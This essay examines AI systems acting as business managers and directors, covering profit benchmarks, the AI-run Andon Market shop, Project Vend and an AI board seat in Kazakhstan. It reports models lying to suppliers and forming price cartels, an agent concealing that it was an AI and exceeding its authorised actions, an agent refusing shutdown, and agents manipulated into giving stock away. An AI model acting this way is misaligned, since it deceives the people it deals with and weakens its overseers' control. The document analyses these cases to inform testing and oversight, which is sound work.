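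A second simulation, *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.6 Sol and which CEO-Bench does not include. *CEO Arena* placed eight companies in the same market for 500 days, each run by a different language model and starting with $500,000 in cash. It ran 27 markets in total, using three random seeds. In 24 of them, a rule-based program replaced one of the models, so the program and each model had 24 results. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

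| System | Average result in CEO Arena | Bankruptcies in CEO Arena | Bankruptcies in CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| Rule-based program | −$47,000 | 0 of 24 | A different program |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 of 24 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 of 24 | 1 of 3 |

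Three models beat the rule-based program here, so Chen and colleagues' finding that simple rules beat every model doesn't carry over to this market. Yan and colleagues had tuned the program on 75 separate simulated worlds, which is fairer to the models than tuning it on the test itself, although those worlds had nine companies instead of eight. Qwen's narrow profit is less secure than the other two models' profits, because it turned into a loss in some repeated runs.

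Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs of one simulated company and in none of 24 runs of another, CEO Arena. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The two simulations have different rules, and the software around the model also differed, so a company can infer little from the failure rate in one about the other, and presumably even less about its own business. Even with no bankruptcies, the 24 CEO Arena runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The true limit is probably higher, because the results come from overlapping groups of rivals on only three seeds.

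Avoiding bankruptcy is also a low standard. Only 16 of the 216 simulated companies went bankrupt, but 145 ended up worth less than at the start.

Yan and colleagues also measured each model's effect on its rivals by comparing the market when the model ran a company with the same market when the rule-based program ran it. Putting Sol in charge made its own company $132,000 better off and the seven others $221,000 worse off in total. Astra's company gained $116,000, and the others gained $350,000 in total. Sol seems to have taken more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. Shareholders may not mind if their company profits at its competitors' expense, but a test on a single company can't show what would happen if several firms in an industry let such systems set their prices.

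### GPT-4o and 344 people at the head of a car company

In the best-known comparison of AI with people, 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company in a game played between February and July 2024. The human players included college students and senior executives of a South Asian bank, according to Entrepreneur. Each player had to increase the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible.

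Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that GPT-4o did better than the human participants on profit and market share. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner. Business Insider's *AI largely beat human CEOs in an experiment* (2024) attributes this to "black swan" events, rare shocks that nobody planned for, such as a pandemic. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said the model was bad at handling abrupt changes and changes that required a new way of thinking.

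This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because GPT-4o is more than two years old. Students are also a weak stand-in for chief executives, and Mudassir founded the company that designed the game. The design is still useful because the game scored survival separately from profit. A test that reported only profit and market share would have made GPT-4o look like the better chief executive and would not have shown why it lost the job.

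### Vending machines and dishonest profits

Vending-Bench 2 is a smaller simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. The model starts with $500, runs a single vending machine for a simulated year, and tries to finish with as much cash as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with refund requests, and some suppliers are dishonest or go out of business.

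GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but this is a calculation and not the result of people playing. The ranking also differs from that of CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 with the vending machine and lost most of its money at NovaMind, while Fable 5, the best model at NovaMind, made only about $5,700 with the vending machine. (Results from real ventures are more modest still: those shown on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* have made a handful of sales and small losses.)

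Vending-Bench is more useful for what it reveals about conduct. The score is again money alone, and Andon Labs reads the models' messages to find out how they earned it:

- Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as better behaved than its predecessors and worse at making money.
- Fable 5 told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, which was a lie. In other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
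- Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law and later moved towards it anyway. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs against other models.
- Three models from September 2026 did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

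These results don't establish that dishonesty generally increases profit, since GPT-6 Sol made much more money than Opus 5.5 and both deceived people. But a company that chose its AI purchasing manager by profit alone could easily pick one that cheats, and it couldn't judge its legal risk from the profit figure.

CEO-Bench would miss almost all behaviour of this kind. Its simulated competitors follow formulas and can't agree to fix prices, and Chen and colleagues left out legal compliance to keep each run affordable. They had a good reason to use formulas. In Vending-Bench a language model plays the suppliers, and they point out that it may reward promises no real supplier would believe. But a test of honesty needs somebody the system can lie to. A benchmark could let formulas determine the profits and use conversations with simulated suppliers only to record whether the system told the truth.

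### What a test for a senior job should add

Suppose the packaging manufacturer is considering an AI system to run all its purchasing. Several hundred runs in a simulator built on its own data would show how the system handles ordinary trading. Published tests cover some of what the runs would miss, but none of those described here covers all of it. What score the system should need for each permission is a separate matter.

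Ordinary runs contain few rare shocks, so the tester should add them deliberately. Say that the manufacturer loses its main supplier in 5% of years. The system ruins the firm in 40% of those years and in 1% of normal ones. Its overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295,

or about 3% a year, and the lost supplier accounts for two thirds of it. Yet 60 random one-year runs would include only about three such years, too few to reveal the weakness. It would be better to run 100 years with the shock and 100 without, then weight the results by how often the shock happens. The weights will be guesses, and the worst shock may be one that nobody thought to include. The tester should therefore also invent shocks that don't resemble anything in the system's training data, since the Cambridge game suggests that a model can do well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones.

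To test honesty under pressure, the tester could put the simulated firm a week from bankruptcy and introduce a supplier who will extend credit if told that a large order is on its way. Running the same scene with a healthy firm would show whether the threat of failure makes the system lie more. The number of lies should be reported separately from profit, because in a combined score a system could make up for its lies by earning more. Good conduct in a simulation is weaker evidence of good conduct in a real job, because models often infer that they may be in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did so while running the vending machine, when it recalled details of the benchmark's own paper.

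After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the company's products, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but what 0% rules out depends on the number of trials. After 100 trials with no violations, the true rate could still be 3%.

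A purchasing version of the test could give the system a limit of £10,000 per order and make the best offer cost £10,500. The system might negotiate, choose another supplier or ask for permission. It might also split the purchase into two orders of £5,250, each within the limit. A test that checked only the size of each order would pass the system, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the limit is for and look for ways of evading it.

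Finally, the system should know when to refer a decision to a person. Neither CEO-Bench nor CEO Arena gives the model a superior to ask. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be wrong (e), how likely the person is to be wrong (h), the cost of a wrong decision (L) and the cost of interrupting the person (R). The system should refer the matter when

(e − h) × L > R.

If a bad order costs £10,000, an interruption costs £100 and the purchasing director gets 2% of such decisions wrong, the system should ask her whenever its own chance of error is above 3%. If she is no better than the system at that kind of decision, it should never ask on these grounds, however large the order. A tester who knows the right answers can count both the decisions the system should have referred to the director and the referrals that wasted her time. Without the second count, a system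 could get a perfect score by referring everything.

The rule works only if the system can estimate its own chance of error. CEO-Bench partly tests this by having the model forecast its cash four weeks ahead each week. In the early weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that always went bankrupt. A purchasing test could have the system estimate the probability that each order will arrive on time, then compare the estimates with what happens. If only 70% of the orders to which the system gives a 95% chance arrive on time, it will make too many decisions on its own.

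TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard profit target and a weak route for raising problems may learn that raising them changes nothing. A realistic test would therefore have the system raise problems with a director who sometimes replies late, refuses, or tells it to hit its target anyway.

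## A shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, also puts AI agents in charge of real businesses with staff, landlords and customers. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco, at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the debit card to an AI agent called Luna and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

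Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was cheaper than Anthropic's best model at the time. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, it works with several subordinate agents and has access to the shop's banking, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. Its instructions are to work around the clock and make decisions on its own. Employees write to it on Slack, and customers talk to it on a telephone in the shop.

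### What Luna decided alone

Luna chose a "slow life" theme and stocked the shop with board games, candles, art prints and books. It set the prices and opening hours, designed the logo and hired a muralist to paint it on the wall. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, it also ordered the internet service, the rubbish collection and the security system. It booked the internet installation for a Sunday and only then asked an Andon Labs employee to be there at 8 a.m.

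Luna also hired the staff. It wrote the job advertisement, set the pay and posted it on Indeed, a recruitment website. More than 100 people applied. Luna rejected many of them immediately and interviewed about 20 by video call, with its camera off. The interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes and about half led to an offer, according to RetailWire. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), Petersson said that some offers came after about three minutes and that the founders watched the process without intervening. Two people were working in the shop when it opened. Luna made the job offers itself, unlike the voice agent in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, which left them to human recruiters.

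Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna described its authority in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website. That week, it wrote, it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule, all without human approval. It referred broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertainties about strategy to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs.

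Other accounts describe different limits on Luna's authority. Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000, but according to the same report, the Andon Labs team still approved significant purchases. A reporter for SFGate, whom Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes at length, wrote in September that people had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. A reader of the technology forum Hacker News had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's. Luna responded in a post with examples it had chosen itself, so they can't settle how much it decided on its own.

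It can be hard to tell whether people or an AI agent made even a small decision. Andon Market opened without price tags, so customers had to ask Luna what things cost. The Star reports that the founders chose this so that customers would talk to the agent, while Schäfer reports that Luna chose it. The employees eventually ignored the instruction and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices.

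### Sales, spending and the missing rent

In April the founders said that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods. The Star reported a loss of $13,000 at about the same time. That is the difference between the two figures, so the reported loss probably leaves out the rent and treats all unsold stock as worthless.

The latest published figures are from September. Schäfer, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that after about four months the shop had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000, and that Luna's use of Anthropic's models had cost about $26,000. Sales of about $6,250 a month didn't cover the rent. The average product sold for about $31, while the AI alone cost more than $32 per product sold.

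About $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained, but this balance seems to understate the loss. The Andon Market website listed 56 opening hours a week in the spring. One employee at $22 an hour for those hours would cost about $21,000 over four months. Known or likely costs then include:

- $30,000 in rent
- $26,000 for the AI
- $21,000 in wages
- $15,000 for the first stock

These costs add up to $92,000, or $67,000 after subtracting sales, but the balance had fallen by only $38,000, so somebody else is presumably paying some of the bills. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes an employee as saying that Andon Labs and Anthropic would cover rent and operations for three years, with no pressure on the store to make a profit.

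A new shop often loses money in its first months, and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. The founders never expected the business to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted in April that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not make a profit in that time. This is a small piece of evidence that Luna should not be the one to judge when it needs help.

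The founders also told KTVU that they would switch to newer models as they came out. But Luna was still running on Sonnet 4.6 in mid-August, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), so the shop's record is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes, but if it also cost more to run, the shop would need a lot more sales to cover the extra cost.

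### Which failures would a better model fix?

| Kind of failure | Examples | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale; priced a book at $48 when its cover said $25 | A better model, with limits on unusual orders until then |
| Lost track of commitments | Scheduled no staff for opening day; muddled the schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days in April | Ordinary scheduling software with alerts |
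| Dishonesty | Claimed to have signed the lease; withheld from applicants that it was an AI system | Disclosures that the agent can't remove |
| Missing tools and powers | Could not stock shelves or give a notarised signature | A named person who does these jobs |

Better models should help most with judgement. Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, made the same sort of mistake as Luna. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). A system that reliably checked that the business could use what it ordered would avoid these mistakes. Until then, a person could confirm any first order above a certain quantity, which would take a few minutes a week.

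Forgetting to staff a shift is a different problem. A simple program can warn a manager that nobody is working on Friday without understanding retail. A better model might remember more, but it would be odd to wait for one. The software around the model may also cause some of the forgetting, just as the choice of software changed the results in CEO-Bench.

The false statements seem to have had more than one cause. Before the opening, Luna told an NBC reporter by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the shop. The shop didn't sell tea, and Luna emailed a correction within minutes. Petersson blamed the voice system, which ran on a cheaper Google model, and Andon Labs started communicating with Luna only in writing. But Luna also claimed in writing to have signed the lease, and it offered to visit an artist's studio. Better models may well make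 fewer of these mistakes.

Luna chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It told Andon Labs that mentioning the AI in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The muralist didn't know at first either, and told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam". Luna's reasoning makes sense for an agent whose only instruction is to make a profit, so a more capable model might conceal things more skilfully. In Andon Labs' simulations, newer models still deceived suppliers. The company could have solved this particular problem by disclosing the AI in a fixed sentence at the top of every advertisement and email.

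Some failures are hard to classify. By September the shop still had no permit for its sign and awning. An employee told *Der Spiegel* that a human manager would have got one long ago. Luna may have lacked a tool for dealing with the city, or it may have forgotten to follow up. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it got stuck in a website's country menu. A better connection to the website might have prevented that mistake, even though it looks like bad judgement.

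### Project Vend

Andon Market grew out of Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small vending business at Anthropic's San Francisco office from 2025. The agent, Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff. It was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it responded quickly when an employee's joke led others to ask for tungsten cubes.

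The agent was bad at making money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including one of the cubes. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out. Anthropic attributed some of the failures to how it had set up the agent and others to the model's limits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's agents in general "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves", and found that none had made a meaningful profit even though the company regularly intervened.

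For the second phase, Anthropic added new tools and better business procedures, and Claudius got an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse, and by December 2025 reporters had manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock.

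Petersson thinks the vending business has since improved enormously. In June 2026 he said of the office machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He is a founder assessing his own product, and no published accounts support his claim. But *Fortune* magazine's staff tried a related agent, Vendo, before a conference, and it resisted their tricks much better than the newsroom machine had. It rejected an order backed by a forged letter on hotel stationery. It then lost track of several genuine orders, recorded some goods as bought when they weren't, and bought everything the night before the event.

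This suggests that AI agents are overcoming some kinds of failure faster than others. Andon Labs' agents seem to have become harder to fool between the two newsroom trials, but they still had difficulty keeping track of many tasks. The trials differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. Petersson said that AI does better with simpler operations, and that shops and cafés are harder because they involve contractors, employees and city regulators.

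### An AI agent as a boss

In April, Luna paid its one male employee $24 an hour and its two female employees $22. It told The New York Times that he had more experience. That may be a fair reason, but a human owner who saw this pay gap would want to check it. Luna also examines still images from a security camera. After one showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the rules in the staff handbook. Petersson told NBC News that this felt "dystopian".

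The most serious decision, in August, was whether to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

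Luna only advised on the firing, despite headlines that an AI had fired someone. A person had to act before anything happened to the employee, which puts the decision at level 4 or 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. Andon Labs also had much of the real authority, because it raised the problem, pointed Luna towards the relevant rules and framed the question. Few managers would have answered that a person who was late for three shifts in four was a good fit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also suspected that the founders had led Luna to its decision. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

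Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna may have kept the employee on longer partly because it had forgotten its own policy, so this case is weak evidence that AI managers are lenient. An agent with a better memory could be much stricter, and Petersson worries that companies are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

The employees don't seem to feel oppressed. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had. Another, in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also said he was almost running the shop himself, and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes stays at the front so the shop isn't unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover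 for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority goes to whoever has the information, explains this well. The employee can see the shop, while Luna sees only photographs of it. In an office where all the relevant information is in emails and databases, an AI could easily be better informed than the employees, who would then have less room to ignore a bad instruction.

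Andon Labs also protects the shop's workers. It is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, and it says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Any company that used an agent as a manager would still be the legal employer, since software can't be a party to a contract, but it might not guarantee anyone's hours or have founders who read the agent's messages for research. Good experiences at Andon Market are therefore weak evidence about what working for an AI manager would be like at a firm trying to cut costs.

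Applicants have less protection than employees, because they may never learn that software rejected them. The Stockholm café's agent screened applications, interviewed people and made job offers by itself. The café passed a labour inspection, but its rejections could also raise an issue under Article 22 of the GDPR, which a labour inspector wouldn't necessarily check.

### Delegation or a supervised trial?

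Andon Labs' profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, calls safety from human review "a mirage" and describes the company's aim as organisations without people in the loop. In practice the company gave Luna different degrees of authority over different decisions:

| Decision | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Routine stock, prices and hours | Decided | Set the overall budget |
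| Hiring | Decided | Watched |
| Significant purchases | Proposed | Approved, according to NBC News |
| Dismissal | Recommended, after a prompt | Reviewed and carried out |
| Lease | None | Signed and remained liable |

So the shop tested delegation for everyday retail decisions and supervised the AI on decisions that could do serious harm. The supervision was a sensible way to treat the staff, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The losses are a fair measure of Luna's buying if the founders approved every large purchase unchanged, but they understate how badly it would have bought alone if the founders blocked its worst ideas. The founders could settle this by publishing every approval, refusal and prompt, with what Luna had proposed before each one.

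It is much clearer that Andon Labs answers for the results. Luna wrote that if the shop failed, "it's my failure", but Luna has no money to lose. The lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, almost three times what it gave Luna to spend. When Luna bought too many candles, an identifiable company paid for them. This counts against the IBM slogan, but only mildly, because Andon Labs gets research and publicity from mistakes that an ordinary shopkeeper could not afford.

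The company could also stop the experiment, though agents may not always cooperate. When a *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a person, it refused. That could be the right response to a customer, since otherwise anyone could close the business with a message. But it means an owner needs a way to cancel the payment card and cut off the agent's access without relying on the agent.

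Petersson recommends that large companies begin with a "shadow copy", in which an AI system runs the company on paper alongside the real managers. This puts no money or jobs at risk. It works for choices whose results the company will see anyway, such as a sales forecast, but less well for a shop, because nobody can observe how many people would have bought a candle it never stocked. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its platform that outsiders can use to run their own organisations, initially through a waiting list. Results from many businesses would be much stronger evidence than those from one shop, provided that the failures were published too.

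### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

In July 2026, a start-up called Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small online retailer or business-software company for up to $1 million and have an AI system run it. Skyfall's founders built Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the system would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the acquisition documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to document any failures publicly.

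Skyfall announced this as a plan, and IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) also describes the purchase as planned. Even if Skyfall had bought a company on the day of the announcement, the six months would not end until January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it met the target.

The plan has one clear advantage over Andon Market because Skyfall can compare an existing company's results before and after the AI system takes over. But revenue is a poor target. Suppose the company has annual sales of $400,000 and costs of $300,000. If the AI system doubles sales by spending an extra $600,000 on advertising, it meets its target but turns a $100,000 profit into a $100,000 loss. Publicity about the experiment could also bring in customers, as it did at Andon Market. Skyfall would learn more if it bought two similar companies for $500,000 each, left one with its human manager,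 gave both the same advertising budget and compared their profits.

The duties reserved for people are also mostly administrative. Signing documents and filing taxes make someone answerable to the authorities, but these duties don't include watching for bad decisions. As the owner, Skyfall could presumably overrule its AI system at any time. If it does, the company should report when and why, because otherwise a rescue by the founders would look like a success for the AI.

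## An AI system with a vote on a board of directors

Luna could spend Andon Labs' money but held no legal office. In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan gave an AI system a seat and a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund controls the national railway and many of the country's largest oil, gas, uranium and power companies. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026).

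### SKAI's appointment and first meeting

The system is called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence. It uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio. SKAI analyses internal rules, outside regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's launch statement, *First in the Region* (2025). Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026) reports that SKAI appears on a screen at board meetings as a young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns.

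Like a chief executive's messages, an archive of board decisions may not identify the mistakes it contains, and there may be many. In December 2026 Tokayev said that the fund had been on the wrong track from the beginning, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*. If he is right, SKAI's main examples of good judgement come from 17 years of decisions at a badly run fund.

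SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025, according to the date on *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The percentage matches those figures, but another comparison in the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), looks wrong. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. There can't be fewer contracts than producers unless some producers shared a contract. The mistake could have come from SKAI, whoever supplied the data, or whoever wrote the account.

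*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. The government's account describes reports and instructions to management but no votes, so there is no way to tell how SKAI voted or whether it ever disagreed with anyone.

Birchall also reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI stayed on the board, but official descriptions of its role have become more modest. The launch statement called it an independent member. The fund's later report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, counts four independent directors, all of them people, and lists SKAI only as a member. In 2026 the national railway company, which the fund owns, filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong. The document's section on the fund, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes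 SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and the quality of decisions.

The pilot lost its most prominent supporter on 11 November 2026, when anti-corruption officers detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap", on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. A successor took over on 1 December, and Tokayev gave officials a month to propose reforms of the fund. A director can catch only what reaches the board, and managers decide most of that, so the detention doesn't show that SKAI failed as a safeguard.

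### When one vote in eight matters

The effect of SKAI's vote depends on how many people are on the board, and that number has changed several times. *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange (KASE), lists six members just before SKAI joined as the seventh member. A seventh person joined in December 2025 and left in March 2026, and a replacement joined on 24 April.

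Suppose that everyone attends, a simple majority passes a resolution, and the chairman has no casting vote. A resolution then needs four votes on a board of six people and SKAI, the same number as it would need with the six people alone. SKAI's vote can therefore pass a resolution on which the people are split three to three, but it can't block one that four of them support.

With seven people and SKAI, the effect reverses. A resolution needs five votes out of eight, where the people alone would have needed four out of seven. If SKAI votes in favour, its vote only makes up for the higher requirement. If it votes against, a 4–3 majority of the people becomes a 4–4 tie, and the resolution fails.

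| Board | How the people split | Result without SKAI | What SKAI's vote can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people and SKAI | 3–3 | Fails | Carry the resolution |
| Seven people and SKAI | 4–3 in favour | Passes | Block the resolution |

On every other split SKAI's vote changes nothing. To see how rare these splits might be on the larger board, let p be the chance that each of the seven people votes in favour, and suppose that they decide independently. The chance of exactly four votes in favour is

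35 × p⁴ × (1 − p)³

where 35 is the number of ways to choose four people out of seven. Samruk-Kazyna reports that the board considered 79 matters in 2025. In a year with the same number, the expected results would be:

| Chance that each person votes in favour | Chance of a 4–3 split in favour | Such splits in 79 matters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 22 |
| 90% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

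Directors talk before they vote, so their votes aren't independent, and managers tend to withdraw a proposal that is about to lose. Four of the seven people are independent directors, but the others are the Prime Minister, an assistant to the president and the fund's chief executive, and those three seem unlikely to split very often. The actual number of close votes is probably near the bottom of the table.

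If the chairman, who is the Prime Minister, had a casting vote, a 4–4 tie on the larger board would go his way. SKAI could then defeat a resolution supported by four of the seven people only if he was one of the three against it. It could also carry a resolution that only he and two others supported. In both cases, SKAI's vote would help him beat a majority of the people on the board. The government he heads is the fund's sole shareholder and appointed SKAI.

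SKAI's advice could matter much more than its vote. Suppose the seven people lean 5–2 in favour of buying a power station. If SKAI votes against, the purchase still passes 5–3. But if its risk analysis persuades two of the five to change sides, the purchase fails whether or not SKAI has a vote. The government says SKAI can produce recommendations on every agenda item, so its advice could affect all 79 matters, though there is no published evidence that it has changed anybody's mind.

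Control over the advice matters for the same reason. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn their wording. Someone who can reword the prompt before a meeting may be able to choose SKAI's recommendation, and therefore its vote. SKAI may have a formal right to vote while its operators control what it does, whereas most of the AI systems discussed so far risked having real authority without formal authority.

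### If a court rejects SKAI's vote

The legal objection is that under Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, a director "may only be a natural person", meaning a human being. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov examined the problem for investors in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, pointed to a provision in its own special law under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision covers who elects directors, not who is eligible. The special law sets no eligibility rules, and it says that the general company law applies unless the special law provides otherwise.

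The effect of removing SKAI's vote from a resolution depends on the count. If six people and SKAI all voted in favour, the resolution still has a majority, with six votes. If three people and SKAI outvoted the other three, removing SKAI's vote leaves a tie, so the resolution never had a majority. If four people voted in favour and three people and SKAI voted against, the minutes will record a rejection, but on a correct count the board approved the proposal.

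SKAI could also affect whether a meeting was valid. If the rules require half of the members to be present, three people and SKAI would be enough on a board of eight. If SKAI did not count as a member, only three of seven would be present, which is too few. Ospanov raises a related question about votes by post or email, where each member returns a signed ballot. Somebody presumably has to sign for SKAI. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and a court might decide that SKAI was delegating its functions to the operators who load its documents or sign its ballots.

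Invalidating a board decision could have serious financial consequences, because the board decides on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and on bonds and other borrowing worth at least 1% of the fund's equity. If a court cancelled a bond issue after investors had paid, someone would have to work out how to undo the transactions. Ospanov advises investors to ask for written assurances of compensation if SKAI's participation invalidates a decision.

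A lawsuit is less likely than this suggests, because few people can bring one. Under the provisions that Ospanov sets out, a shareholder can challenge a board decision that harms its interests or the company's, but the government is the fund's only shareholder. A director can challenge a decision if he was absent or voted against it. In practice, that leaves a dissenting director who is willing to sue over an appointment that the government made. The risk is therefore small for most resolutions and greatest for a close vote on a large transaction, where at least one director is unhappy and SKAI's vote decided the result.

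### Why company law wants people

Other countries have similar rules. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain's Companies Act 2006 originally required only that at least one director be a natural person, so other companies could hold the remaining seats, though a 2015 act provides for banning most such appointments. An AI system could not hold a seat in either case, because the law does not recognise it as a person of any kind.

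These rules make sense because directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves, use reasonable skill, and put the company's interests before their own. A director who breaks these duties may have to compensate the company, though Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness if they were not disloyal or acting in bad faith. British courts can also disqualify an unfit director from running any company for up to 15 years.

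None of these penalties works on a program, which has nothing to lose. A court could order the fund to switch SKAI off, but another company could install an identical copy the next day. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law".

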